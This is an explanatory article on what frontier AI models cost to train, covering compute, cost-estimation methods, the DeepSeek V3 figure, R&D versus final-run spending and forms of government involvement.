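# What frontier AI models cost to train, and how government involvement would change who pays and who can train them

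## What is bought when a frontier model is trained

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in the world when it is released. The research institute Epoch AI counts OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, buildings to house them, electricity to power them, and researchers to decide what to run. Published figures for the cost range from a few million dollars to about a trillion. They differ mostly because they cover different things: one computation, a year of a company's research, a data centre, or contracts that last almost two decades.

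### Training and inference

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output. Training sets these numbers in two stages. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text and other data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of data. In post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The final training run is the pre-training and post-training computation that produces the released model.

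Inference means running the finished model, for customers or inside the company. A developer pays for a training run once, but the cost of inference grows with use. The same chips can handle training and inference, so outsiders have difficulty separating the two costs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats its computing power as one pool and does not disclose how it decides the split, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

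### FLOP, chips and clusters

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The think tank IFP gives an estimate of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. An iPhone 12 would need more than 60,000 years to do that many operations.

AI chips shorten that time because each performs many operations in parallel. Nvidia sells the best-known kind, graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Nvidia's H100 can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the precision common in training. Analysts measure mixed collections of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on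 the electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed for its data centres.

No training run reaches its chips' peak speed, because the chips wait for data from memory and from one another. The share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilization. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training at two Chinese developers, whose chips match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and connections. They assumed less for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage generating answers. Lower utilization makes a run longer and therefore more expensive. 20,000 H100s would take about five weeks to complete GPT-4's estimated training computation at 35 per cent utilization, and nearly twelve weeks at 15 per cent.

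A cluster is an installation in which thousands of such chips work together on one computation. The chips sit in servers with ordinary processors and storage, and fast network equipment links the servers. The servers also need cooling systems, substations and a building. People in the industry describe a cluster's size by its electrical power. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, a contemporary of GPT-4, needed 35 megawatts. Developers now plan in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is nearly thirty times as much.

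### Why developers buy more compute each year

In AI, "compute" means computing power, both the chips and the calculations they perform. Larger models trained on more data have tended to perform better, and both the added size and the added data require more compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) attributes much of the progress in AI so far to growth in compute. A developer that stops buying compute while its rivals continue therefore risks falling behind.

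An Epoch study of 500 systems, described in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, found that the number of chips in leading clusters and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Together, these increases double a cluster's performance about every nine months. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown at a similar rate, about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

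Compute bills have risen even though better chips and software make each operation cheaper, because use has grown faster than prices have dropped. Axios, in *AI's compute wars* (2026), called this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of a resource in total once it becomes cheaper to use. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Both figures include inference as well as training.

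### Four quantities that share one name

Writers use "training cost" for at least four quantities, and the table gives one dated figure for each. Three are estimates from Epoch's staff. The fourth comes from the registration statement Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public, which Observer covered in *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

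| Quantity | Example | Amount | Question it answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | OpenAI, 2024: all final runs behind its released models | about $500 million | What must a rival spend to repeat the run? | Denain and Wu |
| A year's R&D compute plus staff | OpenAI, 2024: R&D compute only, without staff | about $5 billion | What must a developer raise each year? | Denain and Wu |
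| Cluster cost | Typical one-gigawatt US data centre, May 2026 | $38 billion | What must an investor or a treasury put up in advance? | Epoch AI |
| Multi-year commitments | Anthropic, filing of 10 November 2026: contracts up to 2045 | $900.9 billion | What has a company promised to pay in future? | Observer |

**The final training run.** A developer buys chips that last for years and uses them for a run of weeks or months. The amortized cost of the run is the share of the hardware's purchase price that the run uses up, plus the energy. Cottier and colleagues calculated this cost for 45 models and found that it had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, a trend that would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. Pricing the same chip-hours at cloud rental rates gave results about twice as high on average. The $500 million in the table is an estimate of compute spending on several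 models, so a single run cost less. Some published estimates are much lower. Denain and Wu put the compute for Hailuo 02, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, at about $18 million, with a plausible range from $5 million to $51 million.

The amortized cost of the training run is useful for estimating what a rival would spend to imitate a model. A rival that already knows which methods work can skip much of the research needed to find them and pay for little more than the run. But it still needs access to a large enough cluster, and the amortized cost leaves out most of that cluster's price.

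**A year of research and development.** R&D compute covers experiments, synthetic data generation, models that are never released, and final training runs. The final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Salaries are an additional cost. Cottier and colleagues closely examined the development of four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost, including pay in company shares.

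Anthropic's accounts show how much such budgets have grown. In 2025, $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses went to compute and infrastructure, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the first half of 2026 alone, it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, of which Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A developer has to cover sums like these every year from revenue or investors, whether or not a new model succeeds. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

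**The cluster.** The whole price of the cluster is due before the first training run can start. The $38 billion in the table buys servers, networks, the building and the power equipment for a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, and running it costs another $0.9 billion a year. In Epoch AI's model, the total comes to about $8.5 billion a year when the upfront cost is spread over the equipment's working life and the cost of capital is included. A training run that occupied the entire site for three months would therefore account for roughly $2 billion, while the site itself cost nearly twenty times as much to build. The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the servers stay useful. It is about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

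Prices per gigawatt also depend on which power is counted. In another estimate, Epoch AI puts the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, because cooling and other overheads use part of the facility's electricity.

Developers often train models on clusters that another company built. Much of the capacity belongs to hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that own data centres at the largest scale and rent them out. The company that builds a cluster bears the risk that the chips will lose their value before it recovers their price.

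**Commitments over many years.** Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027. About half of the total, $451.6 billion, falls due before the end of 2030, and the rest extends to 2045, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A week earlier, when the total was $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion of it was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The total excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments that Anthropic expected under agreements with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. The contracts pay for serving customers as well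 as for research, so the total is not the price of training a model.

Spending across the industry is usually measured as capital expenditure, the money that companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) projected that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure would be $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. The 2027 figure covers one year's spending by several companies on many sites, much of it for purposes other than frontier models, so it is not comparable to the single trillion-dollar cluster that some forecasters expect.

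The four quantities overlap, so adding them counts the same chips more than once. When Google builds a data centre and Anthropic rents it, the building and its chips appear in Google's capital expenditure, the rent appears in Anthropic's commitments, and part of that rent appears again in the cost of the next Claude model.

### What counts as government involvement

Private companies own most of the largest AI clusters, according to the Epoch study that ITPro described, and pay for most frontier training. A government can still change who bears the cost and who may train at all. "Government involvement" here covers five kinds of action:

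- Paying: the state spends money, or gives up revenue, to lower a developer's or a data centre owner's costs. It may do this through grants, contracts or tax relief. Most US states already exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, and Epoch AI accordingly enters that tax as zero in its cost model.
- Guaranteeing: the state promises to cover losses if a borrower or tenant stops paying. Such a promise, a backstop, may cost the treasury nothing at first. It lowers the interest that lenders demand, and it leaves taxpayers with the bill if the project fails.
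- Owning: the state holds shares in a developer or owns the cluster itself. It then has a claim on the profits and a direct exposure to the losses.
- Commandeering: the state uses legal powers to direct private chips, factories or services to its own purposes. In the United States the main instrument is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers and finance industrial capacity.
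- Restricting: the state limits who may buy chips, train models or sell them. Export controls are the most familiar example.

One measure can belong under two of these headings. The Trump administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China on condition that the US government receives 25 per cent (ChinaTalk, *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*), which both loosens a restriction and raises money for the treasury. Restrictions may also fall on domestic developers. After Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its models, the government placed it under a formal designation that the company says could endanger billions of dollars in revenue (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*).

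A state-led project would go further than any one of these measures. A government would start the project, which would pool the chips and staff of private companies to train frontier models. It could draw on all five kinds of action: public money for new clusters, guarantees for the companies that build them, a public share in the results, legal orders to secure chips, and security rules on who may take part.

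## How the cost of one training run is calculated

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so most figures are estimates by outsiders. To make an estimate, an outsider needs to know how much chip time the run took and what an hour of a chip's time is worth. Analysts count chip time in chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, so 10,000 chips running for 100 hours make one million chip-hours.

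Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, priced chip-hours in two ways, by the value the hardware loses during the run and by the rent a cloud company would charge. A third calculation added the cost of experiments and staff. From a database of 796 notable models, they kept the 276 that had a compute estimate and came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They then selected the models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when released. They also collected 142 historical prices for 24 kinds of chip.

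### Amortized hardware plus energy

The first method begins with the purchase price of the hardware. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the price of a chip by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. For the A100, the Nvidia chip that came before the H100, they had enough price data to set the server factor at 1.66. An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020, or about $30,600 including its share of the server and the network.

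Hardware loses value mainly because newer chips do more work per dollar. Cottier and colleagues took an earlier estimate that this ratio improved by 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 38 per cent, a year, and let the value of older chips drop at the matching rate:

Value at start of run = purchase price ÷ 10<sup>0.14 × years since the chip became available</sup>

A chip keeps 72 per cent of its value after one year and 52 per cent after two. The A100 in the example would be worth about $16,100 at the start of a run two years later. The cost of the hardware for the run is then:

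Hardware cost = value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the share of its value a chip would lose in a year if it kept declining at its initial rate (0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10). The A100 loses about 59 cents of its value per hour of training. Because the formula uses a straight-line decline, it slightly overstates the cost of long runs. Over a full year, the exact loss would be 28 per cent rather than 32 per cent.

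Electricity comes on top:

Energy cost = price per kilowatt-hour × rated power per chip × share of rated power used × overhead × chip-hours

Rated power per chip includes its share of the rest of the server, and the overhead covers cooling and power distribution. The study assumes that Nvidia hardware draws 75 per cent of its rated power on average, and that the overhead is 10 per cent in data centres owned by the largest companies. A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database. Running one H100 for an hour therefore uses about one kilowatt-hour of electricity, priced here at 8 cents.

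Google did not sell its TPU chips, so they had no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues made a low estimate from manufacturing costs and a high one from the prices of comparable Nvidia chips, then chose a value in between, about $5,000 per chip.

Across the models in the study, chips made up 44 per cent of the cost on average, the rest of the server 29 per cent, the network 17 per cent and electricity 9 per cent. The method leaves out the building, maintenance, data centre staff, training data purchases and interest on loans. In a one-gigawatt data centre in 2026, servers account for 60 per cent of the total cost of ownership, according to Epoch AI. The method counts networks and electricity, which are part of the remaining 40 per cent, but it omits enough to underestimate what a run costs the owner of the site.

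### Cloud rental prices

The second method is simpler:

Rental cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

Cottier and colleagues matched each model with the cloud company its developer was most likely to use, such as Microsoft for OpenAI, and looked up the price nearest to the date when the developer would have obtained the chips. By default, they used the price for a three-year commitment, even for runs that lasted weeks, because it seemed closest to what large customers pay. Quotes they had requested from cloud companies showed that these customers pay much less than the list price.

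Cottier and colleagues attributed the remaining, roughly twofold gap between the two methods to the fact that many frontier developers own their chips and others have private agreements below the public rate. A rental price also has to cover the provider's building, interest, unrented hours and profit, most of which the amortized method omits. The rental figure is therefore a better guide to what a newcomer without its own chips would pay, while the amortized figure is closer to the cost for a company like Google that builds its own.

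Few developers publish both the chip time and the bill, so the estimates could be checked against known spending for only two large models. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3, the training logbook implied a cost of $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million. For BLOOM-176B, a model from the open research project BigScience, the final run cost about $1.2 million, assuming its share of the project's budget matched its share of the project's energy use. The rental method gave $2.0 million and the amortized method $0.8 million. The amortized estimate was too low in both cases, though both models are tiny by current standards.

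### Adding experiments and staff

The third method covers the whole development of a model. It requires a list of the people who worked on the model, so Cottier and colleagues applied it only to GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

To include experiments and failed attempts, they multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for this range was thin. The developers of OPT-175B had estimated their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and smaller versions of BLOOM had used about 63 per cent of that project's compute. OpenAI's ratio in 2024 was much higher, with R&D compute about ten times that of its final runs, but that figure also covers work on models it never released.

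For staff, the formula is:

Staff cost = contributors × share of working time × yearly pay × years of development

The median assumptions were that each contributor spent 20 per cent of their time on the model and that a full-time contributor cost $330,000 a year, including company shares, taxes and benefits. OpenAI listed 284 contributors to GPT-4, which gives a staff cost of about $19 million for each year of development. Both assumptions are very uncertain. The plausible range for working time was 5 to 80 per cent, and the pay data came partly from Google's salaries.

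In the first published results, computing hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of development cost, staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent. A later version of the paper lowered the top of the hardware range to 64 per cent. Much of the staff cost is equity, and without it the range for staff drops to between 19 and 33 per cent. Gemini Ultra had the highest percentage for staff, partly because Google's own chips were cheap and partly because Google listed 941 contributors, many of whom probably did little work on the model.

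### From FLOP to dollars

Often an outsider does not know the chip-hours but has an estimate of the training compute in FLOP. Denain and Wu convert one into the other, and then into money, with a single equation:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is in FLOP per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The expression in brackets is the work that one chip completes in an hour.

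A training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would use about 25 times the compute estimated for GPT-4. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 35 per cent utilization, it completes about 1.25 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour. The run would take about 400 million chip-hours and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $800 million. With 100,000 chips, it would last 167 days.

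The result depends heavily on utilization and the rental price, which outsiders usually have to guess. Epoch AI's guide gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical utilization for large runs, while Denain and Wu's range for pre-training goes down to 15 per cent. Denain and Wu use rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The table shows the cost of the same run across these ranges.

| Utilization | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
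|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 936 million | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 25% | 562 million | $0.8 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 35% | 401 million | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 50% | 281 million | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion |

The highest figure is almost seven times the lowest, although the amount of computation is the same. The cost also depends on the number format, because chips work faster on 8-bit numbers. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for a model trained in that format. At the same utilization, this would cut the cost in the example from $0.8 billion to about $0.5 billion.

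A single utilization figure is misleading because reinforcement learning uses chips less fully than pre-training does. In pre-training, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of words at once and reuse each parameter many times after fetching it from memory. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write its own answers one piece at a time, and for each piece the chip must read the parameters from memory again while doing little arithmetic with them. Some answers also take much longer than others, which can leave chips idle. Denain and Wu put utilization in this stage at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, which shows how little outsiders know about it.

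A small share of the computation can then account for a large share of the cost. Suppose that one fifth of the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilization and the rest to pre-training at 35 per cent. At $2 an hour per chip, pre-training would cost about $640 million and reinforcement learning about $560 million. The total would be $1.2 billion, about 50 per cent more than if all the computation ran at 35 per cent utilization.

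The FLOP figure is itself often an estimate. If the developer discloses the size of the model and its training data, Epoch AI counts the operations with a rule of thumb:

Training compute = 6 × parameters × pieces of training data

Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a piece of data, and about four more when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust that parameter. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of data, so only those active parameters count.

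If the developer does not disclose these numbers, Epoch AI estimates compute from the type and number of chips, the length of the run and an assumed utilization. Converting such an estimate back into chip-hours adds no information, because the utilization cancels out. When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can infer compute by comparing a model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. It labels its GPT-4 estimate "speculative", which means the true value may be about 31 times higher or lower. In such cases, compute can be far more uncertain than price.

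### The forecast of a billion-dollar run

In mid-2024, Cottier and colleagues estimated that training costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.0 to 3.1. A later version of the study, with 41 models instead of 45, gave the same rate. Using rental prices, the rate was 2.6 in the first version and 2.5 in the later one. Without the models trained on Google's chips, whose prices are guesswork, it was closer to 3.

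GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the study at $40 million, followed by Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Gemini Ultra cost less despite using more compute because Google avoided Nvidia's profit margin and the chips it used had lost much of their value by the time training began. These figures cover only the final run. Over the whole development of GPT-4, the hardware cost was about $90 million. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million, twenty times the cost of the final run.

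Cost estimates for individual models are very uncertain. For models trained on Nvidia chips, Cottier and colleagues put the 90 per cent range at 0.3 to 4 times the central value, so GPT-4's final run might have cost from $12 million to $160 million. The estimated growth rate is more reliable, because an error that changes every model's cost by the same proportion does not affect it. Doubling the assumed rate of depreciation, for instance, raised the cost estimates by about 30 per cent but did not significantly change the growth rate.

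The forecast assumed that costs would keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, so the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. Denain and Wu's estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on all of its final runs in 2024 suggests that he was too early, at least about OpenAI.

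Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the best later test of the twofold gap that the older study found between the rental and depreciation methods. Epoch AI describes it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour and the depreciation method, with electricity included, both gave that result. This agreement shows that the gap depends on rental prices at the time.

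The estimate for Grok 4 is well below the $0.8 billion in the worked example for the same amount of compute. The two published figures together imply a utilization of 57 per cent, which is above Epoch AI's typical range. At least one of them may be inaccurate, since both rest largely on vague public statements by xAI.

If costs had followed the trend of 2.4-fold growth a year, the most expensive training run in July 2025 would have cost about $310 million. Grok 4 cost more than that, and growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's trends page, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a faster rate for training costs of 3.5-fold a year. Costs are rising, according to the same page, because training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has improved by only 49 per cent a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by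 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year.

A year after Grok 4, however, the highest published cost was no longer keeping up with the trend. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* plots the costliest run in Epoch AI's database, in 2023 dollars, through July 2026. By then, the costliest run had cost about $400 million, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, while the forecast implied about $740 million. No estimate in the database had reached a billion dollars, with half a year left until the forecast date.

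This does not show that the forecast failed, because a billion-dollar run may already have taken place without appearing in the database. The database can include only models whose cost someone has estimated. By early December, no outside researcher appears to have published an estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Closed models are those whose developers keep the parameters secret, including the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

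The available facts are not enough to calculate what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, cost to train. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), but he did not say how long the run lasted. At $3 per chip-hour, the top of Denain and Wu's range for an older chip, a 30-day run on 100,000 GPUs would cost about $216 million, and a 139-day run would cost about $1 billion.

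Outsiders also can't assume that each new flagship model took more compute than the last. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, although OpenAI probably used more to develop GPT-5 as a whole.

### DeepSeek V3 and the six-million-dollar figure

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3 and put its training cost at $5.576 million. DeepSeek used the rental method. In its technical report, it multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, by an assumed price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours. Nearly all the rest went to training the model to handle longer texts, and post-training took about 5,000 hours.

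The figure is plausible as the price of the final run. V3 has 671 billion parameters but is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of them at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the training run. The chips needed to reach 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak speed to do that in the reported pre-training hours, the same utilization as in the worked example. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, and the chips reached only about 23 per cent of Denain and Wu's peak speed for that format, so the reported hours do not require exceptional performance. V3 was cheap mainly because it needed little computation, about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.

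DeepSeek said in its report that the total excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The total also left out salaries and the purchase of the cluster. At an assumed $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used would alone cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure.

When DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025, many commentators mistook the $5.6 million for the full cost of developing DeepSeek's models and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. The $5.6 million was the cost of renting 2,048 chips for less than two months, while the billions were for equipment that would train and serve many models over several years. The V3 figure also excluded the further reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1.

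A fair comparison is between the costs of two final runs. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The two figures are consistent, because a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost about $160 million at 35 per cent utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. The table compares V3's cost with the other published figures for single runs.

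| Model | Released | Final training run | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | Amortized hardware plus energy | Cottier and colleagues |
| Gemini Ultra | February 2024 (announced December 2023) | $30 million | Amortized hardware plus energy | Cottier and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | $5.6 million | Rental price | DeepSeek |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | "a few tens of millions" | Company statement, method not disclosed | Willison |
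| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million | Both methods | Epoch AI |

Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came out two months after V3, cost several times as much to train, though the two models were not equally capable. That gap is far smaller than the hundredfold or more that commentators got by comparing a training run with data centre budgets. Grok 4's run cost nearly ninety times as much as V3's, mostly because xAI used about 150 times as much compute.

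## Why developing a model costs far more than its final training run

Before the final training run, a developer has to work out what is worth training, and this search takes most of the money. OpenAI spent about a tenth of its R&D compute budget on final runs in 2024. Two much smaller Chinese companies with public accounts, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spent less than a quarter of theirs.

### What the rest of the money buys

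No developer can afford to try every idea on a full-sized model. Researchers instead train small models of several sizes, with and without a proposed change, and extrapolate from the results to predict whether the change will still help at full size. Each of these scaling experiments is cheap, but their costs add up. If testing an idea takes three runs, which use 1, 3 and 10 per cent of the compute planned for the final run, then testing seven ideas costs about as much as the final run, and some of them will turn out to be useless.

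Some large runs fail because hardware breaks down or the training becomes unstable, and engineers have to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. A company may also finish a model and decide it is too weak or too expensive to release. The company still pays for the chip time in both cases. In its breakdown of a company's spending, Epoch AI counts a model that is never released as research, however large it was.

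Developers also use chips to produce training data. An existing model writes problems, solutions or conversations, and a program or another model discards the bad ones, which the developer has still paid to generate. This work is inference, so it has the same low utilization as reinforcement learning. Evaluation is also inference, because the developer has each candidate version answer thousands of test questions to find out what it can do and whether it is safe to release.

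Staff and purchased data add further costs. Epoch AI has broken down the expenses, including pay in company shares, of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the prospectuses they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports written before the company published any accounts.

| Expense, in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
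|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with all other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | included above | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

R&D compute was the largest expense at all three companies, at 42 to 59 per cent of total costs. Staff accounted for 15 per cent at MiniMax and 23 per cent at Z.ai. These staff shares are lower than the 29 to 49 per cent that Cottier and colleagues found for individual models, partly because the company totals include the cost of serving customers and running the business.

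The press reports implied that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, about 7 per cent less than the $7.33 billion the company later reported in its filing. They underestimated its total expenses, which were $12.65 billion, by nearly a quarter. The small error for compute gives some reassurance about the estimate for OpenAI, which also depends on leaked compute figures.

### Epoch AI's comparison of three companies

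In March 2026, Denain and Wu compared what OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai had spent on final training runs with their total spending on R&D compute. Because a company pays for most of the work on a model some months before its release, they matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

| Company | Spending period | Models counted | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
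| OpenAI | January–December 2024 | April 2024–March 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | January–December 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The $5 billion figure for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 is an estimate. Journalists saw documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, and reported $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and added the $3 billion for training. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, R&D compute would be $6 billion, and final training runs would account for about 8 per cent of it. The documents predate the last quarter of 2024, so part of the figure is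 a projection.

GPT-4.5 was the most expensive of OpenAI's final runs. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by running time and hourly price. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, basing the chip count partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The low ends of these ranges give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion. The geometric means of the ranges give about $390 million, roughly four fifths of the total for OpenAI's final runs.

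For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the training compute and converted it to dollars. It estimated 1 to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4o, and 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for Sora Turbo, which generates video. For the first reasoning models, such as o1, it assumed that the additional training took 1 to 30 per cent as much compute as training the underlying model.

MiniMax and Z.ai reported their R&D compute spending, so most of the uncertainty in their case is in the cost of the final runs. Denain and Wu estimated this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew random values for utilization, the rental price and any unknown training compute, calculated the total cost, and repeated this 50,000 times. The spread of the results gives the error range. Each draw applied the same utilization and price to every model. Separate draws for each model would have made the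 range too narrow, because high and low guesses would have cancelled out.

The error ranges are wide, and MiniMax's depends heavily on one model. Denain and Wu attribute about 40 per cent of the company's training compute to Hailuo 02, a video generator whose computing needs they had to guess. They considered the guess reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share of final runs from 22.6 to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. The 12.2 per cent figure is too low because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves the research on Hailuo in the total.

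The sources also conflict on MiniMax's total. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, but Epoch AI's breakdown of expenses gives $142 million for just the last nine of those months. If the nine-month figure is right and MiniMax spent at the same rate in the other three months, final runs would account for about 17 per cent of the total rather than 22.6 per cent.

Z.ai's share is probably too high as well. The company rents most of its computing power but owns some, and its reported figure covers only the fees it paid to others. Including the cost of its own machines would raise total R&D compute spending and lower the share.

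All three percentages are shares of spending. The final runs' share of computation is probably larger, because experiments use chips less efficiently. Jobs crash, researchers stop to find errors, and chips sit idle between runs. If experiments ran at half the utilization of final runs, a final run that took 10 per cent of the money would account for 18 per cent of the computation.

With these corrections, the individual figures change, but final runs remain well below half of R&D compute spending at each company. The result is more convincing because the three companies differ so much in size, with OpenAI's budget more than twenty times Z.ai's.

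### Whether followers need fewer experiments

If most of the cost comes from finding out what works, a company behind the leaders should be able to avoid much of it. It can read their publications, hear rumours, and study how their models behave. It can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is known as distillation. Even just knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide which experiments to drop. A follower would then spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs than a leader does.

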